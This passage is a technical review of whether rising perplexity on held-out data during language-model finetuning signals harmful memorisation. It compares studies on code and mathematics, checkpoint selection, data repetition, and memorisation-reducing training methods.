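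The test has weaknesses when applied to code. It uses a single temperature, which is appropriate only if the model has become equally overconfident everywhere. If the model were much more overconfident about how to begin a function than about closing brackets, some of the rise in perplexity would remain after temperature scaling, even though no ranking had changed. Mukhoti and colleagues also note that temperature scaling does not calibrate a model when the test data differs from the data used to fit the temperature, so a value fitted on CodeFeedback might not suit HumanEval. For these reasons, it is worth checking the rankings directly as well.

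*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model ranks first. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 75.7% with one epoch to 100% with 32. Further training could make the model more confident about those tokens but could not improve their ranking. The researchers did not find a definite cause for the gains on new problems.

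### Evidence that rankings can change

Carlsson and colleagues (2025) reported an effect called hyperfitting, in which training a model to near-zero loss on a small dataset improves its open-ended writing. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's greater certainty could explain this effect. They trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 2,000 text samples for 260 epochs. Perplexity on held-out text rose more than tenfold, but the text the model generated with greedy decoding became more varied, with far fewer repeated phrases.

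If hyperfitting only made the model more certain, lowering the original model's temperature should have the same effect. Li and colleagues therefore lowered it to about 0.59, where the original model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, matched the hyperfitted model's. They then compared the variety of the text by dividing the number of distinct words by the total number of words. The ratio was 0.400 for the original model, 0.397 for the original at the lower temperature, and 0.684 for the hyperfitted model.

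The first two figures are unsurprisingly similar, because a change of temperature should leave greedy text essentially the same. The rankings are more informative. The hyperfitted model's top-ranked token matched the original's at only 57% of steps. In a sample of 256 steps, 26% of the tokens it chose had ranked between second and tenth in the original model, and 13% had ranked below tenth. A fixed preference for certain words did not explain this, since adding such a preference to the original model made its writing more repetitive. Hyperfitting had reordered the tokens in ways that depended on context.

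Over the same training, the model's first choices changed a great deal, but they matched the held-out text about as often as before. Many of the tokens that rose to first place from ranks two to ten were near-synonyms or small variations in style.

This experiment concerned open-ended text, which usually tolerates near-synonyms better than code does, since a different function name can break a program. The training was also much more extreme than Ruan and colleagues' ten epochs on 10,000 examples, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of how many rankings changed in their model.

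If they used greedy decoding for HumanEval, greater certainty alone could not have raised accuracy, because every program would have stayed the same. Some token rankings must then have changed, and the dip in accuracy after epoch 6 would mean that rankings were still changing late in training. If they sampled the programs at random, greater certainty and luck could explain some of the changes in accuracy. Comparing the top-ranked tokens before and after finetuning, on both the reference solutions and the model's own programs, would show how much of the rise in perplexity came with a change in ranking.

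## The view that rising perplexity warns of harmful memorisation

Ruan and colleagues treat rising perplexity as a warning. They argue that an over-memorised model has become "overconfident" and "stubborn", relying on the solution paths it saw in training, and that this does not show in benchmark accuracy when the benchmark resembles the training data. If they are right, two checkpoints with similar accuracy but different perplexity should behave differently on less familiar problems.

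### Two checkpoints from one run

They took both checkpoints from the mathematics run in which GSM8K perplexity rose about 4.5-fold after epoch 3 while accuracy held steady. The "normal" model came from epoch 3 and the over-memorised one from epoch 10.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on unused MetaMathQA problems | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Average accuracy on out-of-distribution tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
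| GSM8K accuracy with added preambles | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Detection of training examples (50 is chance) | 58.5 | 72.2 |

After seven more epochs, the model solved about 11 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a gain smaller than the standard error. But it did worse on unfamiliar problems, was more sensitive to small changes in the prompt and was less accurate at evaluating its own answers. A developer who looked only at GSM8K would have had no reason to choose the earlier checkpoint. The strongest argument for watching perplexity is that it changed a great deal between the two checkpoints, while GSM8K accuracy barely changed.

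For the preamble test, the researchers added a neutral opening to each GSM8K prompt, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." Across four openings, the epoch 3 model lost an average of 1.5 points and the epoch 10 model lost 4.0. The epoch 10 model scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower than the epoch 3 model with every opening.

The test comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, who used it on training problems. They wanted to know whether a model could still solve a problem when it had to depart from the solution it had memorised. They also defined a measure called pre-memorisation accuracy, which for a training problem at epoch m is

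$$\min\left\{\max_{m' \le m}\ \text{Acc}_{m'} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{Perp}_{m'} > p],\ \ \text{Acc}_m\right\}$$

Acc is the share of sampled answers that are correct, Perp is the perplexity of the training solution, and p is a threshold below which the solution counts as memorised. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly in 20% of samples after one epoch, 60% after two and 100% after three, when the perplexity drops below p. Its pre-memorisation accuracy on that problem is 60%, because it gained the last 40 points only once it had memorised the solution.

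Averaged over the training set, this measure explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy for two models on two datasets. Preambles did the most damage on problems where the measure was low. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that models often memorised the entire training set and still did well on new problems. Memorisation was a bad sign mainly when it came before the model had learned to solve the problem in its own way. Test perplexity at epoch 10 doesn't show which happened first.

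Ruan and colleagues used the preambles on test problems, for which the model should have had no memorised solution to repeat. Their result therefore shows that the later model depended more on the familiar prompt format, which is a weaker finding than showing that it recited training solutions.

### Confidence, variety and privacy

The calibration figure is the expected calibration error. The researchers sort the model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

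$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is one of M groups and N is the total number of answers. If 60 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 75% of them are right, while another 40 have a confidence of 0.75 and 65% of them are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. Most of the over-memorised model's answers had a confidence above 0.9.

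Ruan and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. This doesn't estimate the chance that the answer is right, because one improbable mistake in a long calculation can make the answer wrong while barely lowering the average. The size of the error is therefore hard to interpret for either model, but its increase fits the account of growing overconfidence.

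The later model's answers were also more alike in wording and meaning. The same was true for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and variety fell most for Gemma. Variety matters when a system generates several answers and picks one. With three or more samples per problem, the epoch 3 model had higher pass@N (the same measure as pass@k) and did better when a separate reward model chose the best sample. Raising the sampling temperature as far as 2.0 didn't close the gap under reward-model selection. Other finetuning experiments have found the opposite effect on pass@N.

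The last row of the table concerns privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training data, here by checking whether the model gives it a low loss. The researchers tested this on 500 training examples and 500 unused ones. Given one of each, the attack would correctly rank the training example as more familiar 58.5% of the time at epoch 3 and 72.2% at epoch 10. If the attacker accepts false alarms on 5% of unused examples, the share of training examples identified rises from 12.0% to 22.4%. This would be harmful for a model finetuned on medical records or private code, however accurate the model was.

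### Weaknesses in the comparison

Nearly half of the out-of-distribution gap comes from MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Accuracy improved on one of the other tests. MMLU questions normally have four options, so random guessing should score about 25%, and both models scored below that. The models may often have failed to answer in the required form. If so, the drop could reflect worse handling of an unfamiliar format, with little change in the model's knowledge.

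An earlier version of the paper averaged over five other tests, all of them word problems, and found a gap of the same size (69.6% against 67.5%). Every score fell, which makes the pattern more convincing. But again a single test, TabMWP, accounted for nearly half of the gap. Its problems require reading a table, and its score fell from 67.0% to 62.0%, while the other four fell by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The evidence suggests a small general loss and a larger one where the format is least familiar.

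All these figures compare one pair of checkpoints from one run, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another random seed. The preamble gaps are also close to what chance could produce on 1,319 problems. The four tests share the same problems and the same two models, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

More extreme probabilities can explain the overconfidence, the repetition and the higher perplexity, so the calibration and variety results add little to the perplexity result as evidence of lost ability. Most of that evidence comes from the out-of-distribution and preamble results.

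Even those results cannot show that perplexity tracks the harm, because the seven epochs of training between the epoch 3 and epoch 10 models changed more than perplexity. Temperature scaling could lower the epoch 10 model's perplexity without changing its greedy answers to unfamiliar problems. High perplexity is therefore at most a sign of some other change, and two checkpoints are not enough to tell how reliable a sign it is.

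Ruan and colleagues ran none of these behavioural tests on the code model.

### Held-out loss as a guide to later training

Reinforcement learning after finetuning provides better evidence that rising loss can predict trouble. Developers often add this stage, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that a checker accepts. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained models on mathematics in both stages, varying the number of finetuning examples and epochs. Mistral-NeMo-12B's accuracy after finetuning kept improving for up to four finetuning epochs, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two.

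They then tested which measure, taken immediately after finetuning, best predicted the final result. They fitted a straight line to half of the finetuned models and used it to predict the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. For Llama3-8B, accuracy explained 57% of the variation in final results, and loss on held-out finetuning examples explained 88%. For Mistral, the figures were 29% and 79%, with considerable uncertainty. A model with both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another was a poor candidate for further training.

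Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that writes much the same wrong answer every time has no correct solution to strengthen, so the loss of variety that Ruan and colleagues measured could well matter here. In line with this, pass@64 was also a good predictor for Llama3-8B.

It is less clear how large a rise should cause concern. In *SignalReasoner*, a 2026 report on training a small model for wireless-signal mathematics, validation loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71, which is a rise in perplexity from 1.98 to 2.03. The final checkpoint was nevertheless a noticeably worse starting point for reinforcement learning than an earlier one. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) observes that developers often have to try reinforcement learning from several checkpoints to find the right one, because the usual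 finetuning measures track how well the model imitates its training data.

These results concern loss on examples from the finetuning dataset itself. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues did not use loss to compare models finetuned on different datasets, because it would also reflect how much each dataset resembled the validation examples. Similarly, perplexity on HumanEval after training on CodeFeedback also reflects how much CodeFeedback resembles HumanEval. Perplexity on CodeFeedback examples left out of training would be the closer equivalent, but Ruan and colleagues did not publish it.

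### Choosing a checkpoint

Ruan and colleagues recommend finetuning for only one to four epochs, after which developers can use the last checkpoint. Their recommendation for longer training is to choose the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose validation perplexity stays within a certain range, which the paper does not specify.

To show why neither measure is enough alone, they compared checkpoints chosen in different ways for both LoRA and PiSSA, a LoRA variant that builds its added matrices from the most important components of the original weights. The in-distribution figure below averages GSM8K and MATH, and the out-of-distribution figure averages the five word-problem tests.

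| Method | Checkpoint chosen by | Epoch | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 51.70% | 70.56% |
| LoRA | Validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00% | 67.88% |
| LoRA | Out-of-distribution accuracy | 1 | 51.25% | 71.32% |
| PiSSA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 48.45% | 65.46% |
| PiSSA | Validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40% | 65.52% |
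| PiSSA | Out-of-distribution accuracy | 1 | 48.55% | 68.04% |

With LoRA, choosing the checkpoint by perplexity lowered accuracy by 1.30 points on familiar problems and raised it by 2.68 on unfamiliar ones, a trade-off many developers would accept. With PiSSA, it lowered accuracy by 2.95 points on familiar problems and brought no gain on unfamiliar ones. PiSSA's accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell by more than two and a half points between epochs 1 and 2, while validation perplexity was still improving, so a developer watching for a rise in perplexity would have missed the drop.

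Selecting by validation accuracy led to late checkpoints in both cases, probably in part because of where the validation problems came from. MetaMathQA consists of reworked GSM8K and MATH problems, so an unused example may be a rewording of one the model trained on. Memorising the training solutions would then help on the validation set. A developer who finetunes on CodeFeedback and validates on more CodeFeedback could have the same problem if the collection contains near-duplicates.

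The HumanEval run shows why the perplexity limit has to be a range. Of the published epochs, perplexity was lowest before any finetuning, so a developer who minimised it would have kept the original model and given up the gain in accuracy. With a limit 10% above the minimum, the developer would have chosen epoch 2, which had most of the gain, but with a limit of 5% they would still have kept the original model. This is only an illustration, since HumanEval is a test set.

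The advice to stop after four epochs at most does not suit every kind of data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, finetuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. Accuracy on several unrelated tests dipped early and then recovered. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, accuracy rose from 37.5% before finetuning to 55.1% after eight epochs.

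Ren and colleagues also compared two ways of using 640 weight updates. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 51.7% on LiveCodeBench, and one pass over 20,000 gave 45.4%. Broad deterioration appeared only when they trained for 16 epochs at double the usual learning rate and never lowered it. Long reasoning is harder to fit than short answers, so four epochs may leave a model undertrained. These results count against a fixed number of epochs more than against a perplexity limit, because the researchers judged their checkpoints by accuracy and answer length.

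### Merging checkpoints and reweighting the loss

A developer can also avoid choosing a single checkpoint. Checkpoint merging averages the weights of several, or blends an early one with a late one:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{early}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{late}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the early model, α = 1 gives the late one, and α = 0.5 puts every weight halfway between the two. Ruan and colleagues recommend averaging to combine the strengths of different checkpoints, which here would mean the early model's results on unfamiliar problems and the late model's results on familiar ones. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because a network's behaviour doesn't change linearly with its weights. It appeared to help in the experiment by Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, though only on chat data.

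Memorisation-aware reweighting changes the training itself. A weighted loss has the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on one piece of the training data and w_i is the weight it receives. Ordinary finetuning gives every piece the same weight. Reweighting gives less to what the model has already memorised, so that later epochs have less reason to make it still more certain. At epoch 10, the reweighted model did better than the ordinary one on the out-of-distribution tests. However, over half of the improvement came from MMLU-STEM, the test on which both checkpoints in the main comparison scored below chance. The evidence that reweighting preserves general ability is correspondingly thin.

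### Memorisation before perplexity rises

PiSSA's early loss on unfamiliar problems suggests that perplexity can rise too late to serve as a warning. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found the same delay when they measured memorisation more directly. They finetuned eight models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples of tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. After each epoch, they gave the model the first 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a passage from a training example. They counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly under greedy decoding.

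Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity reached its best value, so a model stopped at that point had already memorised a good deal. Stopping at the best task performance led to less memorisation. The mathematics experiments would lead one to expect the opposite, because accuracy there reached its best value later than perplexity did. Which measure reaches its best value first evidently depends on the task.

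The researchers proposed an earlier warning sign, based on partial copying. It compares the model's continuation with the real one and measures the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences that match, in any order. One epoch before the model memorised a passage, that passage usually scored clearly higher than passages the model never memorised. Code snippets showed this progression from partial to exact copying most clearly. The researchers stopped training when the average score on the finetuning data exceeded 20 out of 100.

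They also tried adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \lambda\sum_{g}\bigl[\max\{0,\ p_\theta(g) - p_{\theta_0}(g) - \tau\}\bigr]^2$$

Here g is a short sequence of tokens, and the two probabilities come from the finetuned model and the original one. The margin τ is the largest increase in probability that goes unpenalised, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a margin of 0.2, a sequence whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25 is not penalised. If the probability rises to 0.60, the increase exceeds the margin by 0.30 and the penalty is 0.09 times λ. The comparison requires running the original model throughout training, which adds computation.

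Averaged over the six models in the paper's main comparison, the share of memorised passages was about 18% without any countermeasure, 8.3% with early stopping and 5.5% with the penalty. A rival method called Goldfish loss, which leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the training loss, reached 6.1%. Early stopping left task performance an average of 7.8 points below the best achieved without it, a loss the paper describes as minimal. The penalty lowered performance by about 5 points. For a developer whose data is not sensitive, less memorisation may not justify such losses, since copying a training passage doesn't in itself make a model worse at new tasks.

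Slack and Al Moubayed left code generation and mathematical reasoning to future work, so their threshold of 20 may not suit either task. Correct programs share many short sequences because there are usual ways to open a file or loop over a list.

### The "memorisation barrier" in code finetuning

A model may also know much of its finetuning data before finetuning starts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* that this hinders learning on code. They used OriGen, which has about 222,000 examples in the hardware language Verilog, and Evol-CodeAlpaca-V1, which has about 111,000 examples in several programming languages.

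To estimate what the base model had already learned, they took the 20% of tokens in each example to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averaged their losses. In a ten-token solution, these might be two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, whose losses average about 1.26. A low score means that even the least probable tokens were fairly predictable. The base models' scores on the code overlapped substantially with their scores after finetuning, and were far lower than their scores on TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that could not have been in their pretraining data.

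This comparison doesn't separate memory from predictability. Code follows strict rules and repeats standard patterns, so it should be easier for a model to predict than facts about people who don't exist, even if the model has seen neither. Code written after the base model's training data was collected would have been a better control.

The researchers then removed the examples with the lowest scores and finetuned again. For one model, removing 10% substantially improved pass@1 on VerilogEval, a test of Verilog programming. The best proportion to remove was about 20% for another model, and 30% for the first model on pass@5. The improvement supports their claim that these examples interfere with finetuning, but routine examples that teach the model little would also have low scores.

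Their own remedy, IB-FT, keeps all the data and adds a term to the loss. It is based on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good internal representation keeps what is useful for the prediction and discards the rest:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \ell_{\text{FT}} + \alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q_\phi(z \mid h_\theta(x))\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid z)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

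The first term is the ordinary finetuning loss. For each prompt x, a small added network turns the activity h at a middle layer of the model into a random code z. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of z is from a fixed distribution that is the same for every prompt, so it grows as z carries more detail about the prompt. The last term lowers the loss when z still predicts the solution y. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

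On the human-written part of VerilogEval, results for DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct were as follows.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | All ten samples pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 34.62% | 44.23% | 24.36% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 42.63% | 57.77% | 27.56% |
| IB-FT | 51.99% | 55.77% | 48.07% |

IB-FT solved slightly fewer problems in ten attempts than the ordinary finetuned model, but it solved them far more consistently. This fits poorly with the idea that memorisation narrows the range of a model's answers, because the model trained without IB-FT's treatment against memorisation was the more variable one. Ruan and colleagues count a narrower range of answers among the harms of memorisation, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues count unreliable answers. Both can be faults, but it isn't obvious that one account of memorisation would predict both.

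They also tested Llama-3-8B on HumanEval after three epochs on Evol-CodeAlpaca-V1, a setup fairly close to the one in which accuracy and perplexity both rose. Ordinary finetuning raised pass@1 from 29.09% to 56.70%, and IB-FT raised it to 61.60%, a further gain of about eight problems. Pass@10 rose from 46.95% to 79.27% with ordinary finetuning, so three epochs had not narrowed the model's answers enough to reduce its chance of success over ten attempts. A second HumanEval comparison, with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, is less reliable because the percentages for ordinary finetuning correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 156, although HumanEval has 164.

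None of these experiments tracked perplexity on HumanEval's reference solutions. They suggest that how a model treats familiar training examples can limit how much it gains from code finetuning. But a developer could not have detected this problem from a rise in HumanEval perplexity, because the base model was already familiar with the data before finetuning began.

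## The view that rising perplexity is harmless

Several teams have continued finetuning after loss on held-out examples began to rise, because the model's answers were still improving. If they were right, the rise is a side effect of useful training, and a developer who stops as soon as it appears needlessly ends up with a less capable model.

### Programming contests

The closest precedent for the HumanEval result is AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving programming contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early training run in which the researchers finetuned a 1-billion-parameter model on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems with many human solutions to each. Validation loss began to rise after about 50,000 steps, while training loss was still falling, but the share of problems the model solved kept rising well past that point.

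The researchers suggested that the model was moving probability from atypical solutions to typical ones. Suppose that six of every ten human solutions to a problem sort the input first, and the other four use a less common method. A model gives the two approaches probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and otherwise writes a wrong program. Its average loss from the choice of approach is

$$-0.6\log 0.50 - 0.4\log 0.30 \approx 0.90$$

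If finetuning changes the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.05, the loss rises to 1.30, even though the chance of a correct program rises from 80% to 90%. The loss is lowest when the model uses each approach as often as people do, but a contestant needs only one program that works.

In the AlphaCode run, validation loss rose despite the many reference solutions. This suggests that adding to HumanEval's single reference solution per problem would not stop perplexity from rising. Contest programs also leave more room for variation, since their median length in CodeContests is 606 characters, about four times the median for HumanEval.

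The measure of success strengthens the case that rising perplexity is harmless. For each problem, the model wrote 1,024 programs and the system submitted ten, and the problem counted as solved if any of the ten was correct. A model that wrote the same wrong program every time would do badly on this measure. The model's results kept improving after 50,000 steps, even if its programs became less varied.

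The researchers also looked for copying by finding the longest stretch of text that each generated program shared with the training data. Fewer than 1% of the model's programs shared a stretch of more than 600 characters with a CodeContests solution, compared with about 3% of programs written by people. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading input. The researchers examined 50 generated programs more closely and found no sign that the model had copied the central logic of a solution. When they rewrote some descriptions to ask for the opposite of the original problem, the share of programs that solved the original fell from 17.1% to 0.1%, so the model was not just reproducing a memorised answer to a familiar problem.

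None of these checks compares the model before and after validation loss began to rise. The main result is one curve from one run, and the researchers did not test their explanation about typical solutions. They also thought a better loss measure would be useful in practice, because the solve rate was noisy and took a lot of compute to measure.

### Instructions and open-ended writing

OpenAI made a similar choice with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers finetuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts, many with answers written by contractors. Validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but further epochs improved both human ratings of the answers and scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The team therefore chose its final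 checkpoints by reward-model score. The validation prompts came from different users than the training prompts, so near-copies of the training data are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The paper gives no figures for the gain, and a preference for one answer over another is a looser standard than a set of unit tests. The reward model also overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together. When they instead trained it on all the comparisons for one prompt at once, its validation loss and accuracy both improved. A reward model has to pick one of two answers, and its loss and accuracy both measure that choice. The writing model could produce many good answers that differed from the contractor's, and its validation loss got worse while preference for its answers rose.

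Hyperfitting is a more extreme case. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages, until training loss was close to zero. The perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on other texts rose from 13.1 to 103. People then compared the model's continuations of a passage with the original author's. With greedy decoding, the share of continuations they liked at least as much as the original rose from 25.6% to 42.9%. The share was 34.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without hyperfitting.

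Copying does not explain this. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, and the rating fell only to 41.2% when the researchers blocked such copying. However, the original 8-billion-parameter model with random sampling is a better comparison, and it already scored 38.5%. On shorter continuations, both scored about 50%. Much of the gain from hyperfitting came from stopping greedy decoding from repeating itself, partly by changing which tokens ranked first. Endless repetition is common in long prose but much less so in a five-line function, so the gain may not carry over to HumanEval.

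Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on behalf of OpenAI that developers should compare their pretrained models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which is a drawback if developers use it to set limits. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

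### Many passes over a small dataset

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* provides the most thorough evidence for the view that rising perplexity is harmless. The researchers asked whether training many times on a few examples works better than training once on many. They finetuned three pretrained models on long written-out reasoning, up to 10,000 tokens per example, covering mathematics, coding, instructions and general conversation.

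The researchers updated the weights after every example, so the number of updates equals the number of examples times the number of epochs. In the main comparison, every model received 51,200 updates. One run trained for one epoch on 51,200 examples, another for two epochs on 25,600, and so on up to 128 epochs on 400. For each model, they used the learning rate that worked best for the single-epoch run, which if anything favoured training without repetition.

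They tested the models on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. The table gives averages over the three tests. Pass@N allows 16 attempts per problem for AIME and four for GPQA.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B pass@N | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B pass@N | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B pass@N |
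|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 15.0% | 35.2% | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 54.1% | 25.4% | 54.4% | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 63.8% | 33.4% | 62.8% | 29.1% | 50.3% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 68.5% | 37.6% | 70.9% | 25.7% | 50.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% | 36.2% | 61.6% | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% | 30.4% | 61.4% | 12.4% | 37.6% |

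Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples and 17% after one epoch on 51,200. After the 32 epochs, it had completely memorised its training examples, meaning that its top-ranked token was always the right one. Its loss on 1,000 held-out examples had risen substantially, and its predictions on them had become more certain. A developer who chose the run with the lowest validation loss, or who followed Ruan and colleagues' advice to stop after four epochs at most, would have missed most of the improvement, although that advice was given for shorter solutions.

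The researchers also trained Olmo3-7B on mathematical reasoning from another model, using only examples that ended in a wrong answer in one run and only examples that ended in a right answer in another. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA. The model trained on right answers scored 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4%. The gain therefore can't depend much on memorising correct answers. The researchers suggest that finetuning may mostly draw out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

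In the other experiment, they checked whether repetition made Olmo3-7B lose more of its general knowledge. Many passes over 200 examples lowered its score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, less than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. This weakens the idea that memorisation crowds out other knowledge. But the test compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, without having it write one. It would therefore miss cases where the model gives the right answer the highest probability but fails to write it in the required form, which may be what happened on the MMLU questions in Ruan and colleagues' experiment.

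### Stopping when the model has memorised the data

If validation loss is a poor guide to how long to train, developers need another measure. The researchers propose token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model ranks first, measured on a fixed set of 200 examples. They recommend adding epochs until this share approaches 100% and then stopping, because further repetition brought no improvement in their experiments.

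The rule has a plausible basis, since at 100% accuracy no ranking mistakes are left to correct. It also takes little compute. Someone finetuning on CodeFeedback could apply it without looking at HumanEval, which avoids using the test set for validation.

It is less clear how close to 100% a developer should go. Olmo3-7B had a token accuracy of 98.0% at 16 epochs and 100% at 32, with almost the same test accuracy at both. Qwen3-8B did best at 16 epochs, with a token accuracy of 97.7%, and was slightly worse by the time it reached 100%. Qwen3-4B did best at eight epochs, with a token accuracy of 96.1%. By 16 epochs its token accuracy had risen to 99.9%, but its test accuracy had dropped by 3.4 points. A threshold of about 96% would have worked reasonably well for all three models, but that figure comes from looking at the results afterwards.

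Each row of the table is also a separate run, with its own learning-rate schedule and number of examples. The experiments show how many epochs to plan for, but not whether a developer could safely stop one long run at the same token accuracy, because the learning rate might still be high at that point.

### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the improvement came with a rise in the share of answers that the model finished, from 24% after one epoch to about 89% after 32. The researchers let a model write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and they counted an answer as wrong if it reached that limit before finishing, however good the reasoning was.

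For GPQA, the paper gives the counts for 792 answers, four to each of 198 questions.

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 (30.8%) | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 488 (61.6%) | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 781 (98.6%) | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. If the one-epoch model had finished 98.6% of its answers, with the same accuracy on finished answers, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. Learning to finish answers could therefore account for the whole gain on this test.

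That calculation may understate the benefit of repetition. A model that finishes only a third of its answers probably finishes those to easier questions, so its reasoning could have improved even if accuracy on finished answers stays around 40% when it finishes nearly all of them. The 16-epoch model finished 537 more answers than the one-epoch model and got 212 more right, a rate of 39%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The extra answers therefore reflect real knowledge, but the model may have had that knowledge all along. AIME would be a better test because guessing is nearly useless there, but the paper has no similar breakdown for it.

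A HumanEval solution is usually a few lines long, so a model seldom reaches its output limit while writing one. This source of improvement is therefore mostly absent from the HumanEval experiment, where accuracy changed little after the second epoch. AIME and GPQA are also not coding tests, although the training data included some code. The closest evidence on code is the comparison by Ren, Wang and colleagues, in which eight passes over a small set of mathematical reasoning led to a higher LiveCodeBench score than one pass over a large set. That comparison also involved long reasoning, so part of the gain could have the same cause.

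### When repetition does harm

Repetition reduced some models' accuracy. Qwen3-4B fell from 29.1% at eight epochs to 12.4% at 128. It had already memorised its training examples by 32 epochs, when it scored 22.9%. It then lost nearly half of that accuracy, even though its top-ranked tokens on the training data stayed the same. Qwen3-8B also declined, from 37.6% to 30.4%, while Olmo3-7B stayed at around 38%.

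The decline is hard to interpret because the 128-epoch runs used only 400 examples, so they had both more repetition and less varied data, and either could have caused it. Qwen3-4B also had a somewhat higher learning rate than the other two models, and in Ruan and colleagues' experiments a higher learning rate brought on memorisation sooner. The paper's training settings list a single random seed, and each AIME test has only 30 problems. Still, a fall of almost 17 points is too large to dismiss, so a developer can't assume a new model will behave like Olmo3-7B.

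Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues found that a model that does well before reinforcement learning may also be a poor starting point for it. However, their results support moderate repetition, since in most of their experiments two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

*EvoLM* (2025) tested heavier repetition by finetuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between one and 32 epochs. Scores on familiar kinds of problem levelled off at about eight epochs, and reinforcement learning added less to the models that had trained longest. The paper attributes this to excessive memorisation. However, reinforcement learning also added less when the researchers used more examples, each only once. Some of the decline may occur because a better model has less left to gain.

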